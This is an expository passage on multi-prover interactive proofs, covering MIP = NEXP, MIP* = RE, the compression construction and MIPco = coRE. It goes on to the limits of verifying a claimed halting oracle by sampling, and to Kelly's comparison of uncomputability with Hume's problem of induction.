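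Provers with such a division pass at least 95% of the time, because they always agree when asked about the same point and give different answers for at least 90% of links. If they could hear each other's questions, they could pass every time without a division. Since they can't, each has to answer from a fixed plan, so passing often enough proves that a good division exists. The verifier looks at only two points, however large the network is.

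MIP is the class of problems whose yes answers a verifier can check by questioning several provers in this way. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that MIP equals NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have written proofs that a program can check in exponential time. NEXP includes the problem of whether a program halts within 2^n steps, with no separate limit on its memory. For n = 333, 2^n is more than 10^100.

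MIP* is the corresponding class when the provers share quantum entanglement, which correlates the results of their measurements. Entanglement can't carry messages, but it lets the provers coordinate better than they could with any plan made in advance. In one game, each prover receives a random bit, and their answers must differ if both bits are 1 and match otherwise. They can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement and about 85% with it.

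Shared entanglement can help dishonest provers, but *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) points out that it also lets the verifier set harder tasks. Ji and colleagues proved that MIP* equals RE, the class of problems for which some program eventually confirms every yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no. The halting problem is in this class, and every other problem in it reduces to the halting problem.

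The proof of MIP* = RE turns any program into a game between a verifier and two provers. If the program halts, entangled provers can win with probability 1, or as close to 1 as they like. If it runs forever, they can win with probability at most 1/2. The time the verifier needs depends on the length of the program's text, not on how long the program runs.

The construction relies on compression, which turns a game that takes the verifier about 2^n steps into one that takes about n steps, up to fixed powers. In game n, the verifier runs the program for n steps and accepts if it halts. Otherwise, the verifier plays a compressed version of game 2^n. Game 1 leads to game 2, then to games 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next number has almost 20,000 digits. If the program ever halts, the provers can win some game in this series, and compression preserves this back to game 1. If it never halts, each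 game requires at least as much entanglement as the next, and the requirement grows without limit along the series, so no finite amount is enough to win game 1 more than half the time.

The verifier still needs two provers that can't communicate, which may be difficult to guarantee if one much more capable system controls both. The provers also need more entanglement for programs that run longer, so the result doesn't provide a practical test for a supposed oracle.

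The game also certifies only that a program halts. If the provers lose, the program may run forever, or the provers may have played badly. No similar game with the same kind of entanglement could certify every program that runs forever. If one could, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by searching through all finite strategies for both games until it found a good one for either.

In *MIPco = coRE*, Lin (2025) proved that the result reverses under a more permissive mathematical model of entanglement. In the usual model, each prover measures a separate part of a shared system. In the more permissive model, both can measure the same system, as long as the order of their measurements doesn't matter. These provers can certify that a program runs forever, but not, in general, that it halts. The two models agree for finite systems, so for some programs the provers would have to share an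 infinite system, and nobody knows whether the strategies they would need are physically possible.

### From one answer to all of them

In an interactive proof, the verifier relies on a general fact about its own method. In the sum-check example, a false claim passes the check with probability at most 2/101 for any prover, even an uncomputable one, because the proof of that bound depends only on where lines meet. Someone who accepts only answers that pass such a test doesn't need to trust the prover or understand how it works. But the guarantee doesn't cover answers the verifier hasn't checked.

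Random sampling can justify a belief about most of those answers. Suppose the box has answered a million questions and we can check any of them. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that 500 randomly chosen ones all pass is less than 1%. After 500 successes, we have good evidence that nearly all million are right. But we can sample only from answers we can check, and the impostor makes all its mistakes on programs too long for us to run.

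No set of checks can establish that every answer the box will ever give is right. Trusting all its answers because the checked ones were right is an induction. Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, argues that uncomputable problems closely resemble David Hume's problem of induction, the problem of how to justify expecting the future to be like the past. Watching a program run for a billion steps without halting doesn't prove that it will never halt, much as seeing a billion sunrises doesn't prove that the sun will always rise.

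In both cases, Kelly recommends using methods that settle on the truth without ever indicating that they have, and preferring simple answers. For example, we could believe the box is a halting oracle until one of its answers fails a check. If it is an oracle, we will be right from the start, and if any of its answers is wrong, we will eventually find out.

A preference for simple explanations can favour either the oracle or the impostor, depending on the prior. It can favour the oracle because "It is right about every program" is a simpler description than one that includes a limit of 10^100 steps. But a reasoner who uses the universal prior over computable worlds will favour the impostor, because that prior gives the oracle a probability of zero.
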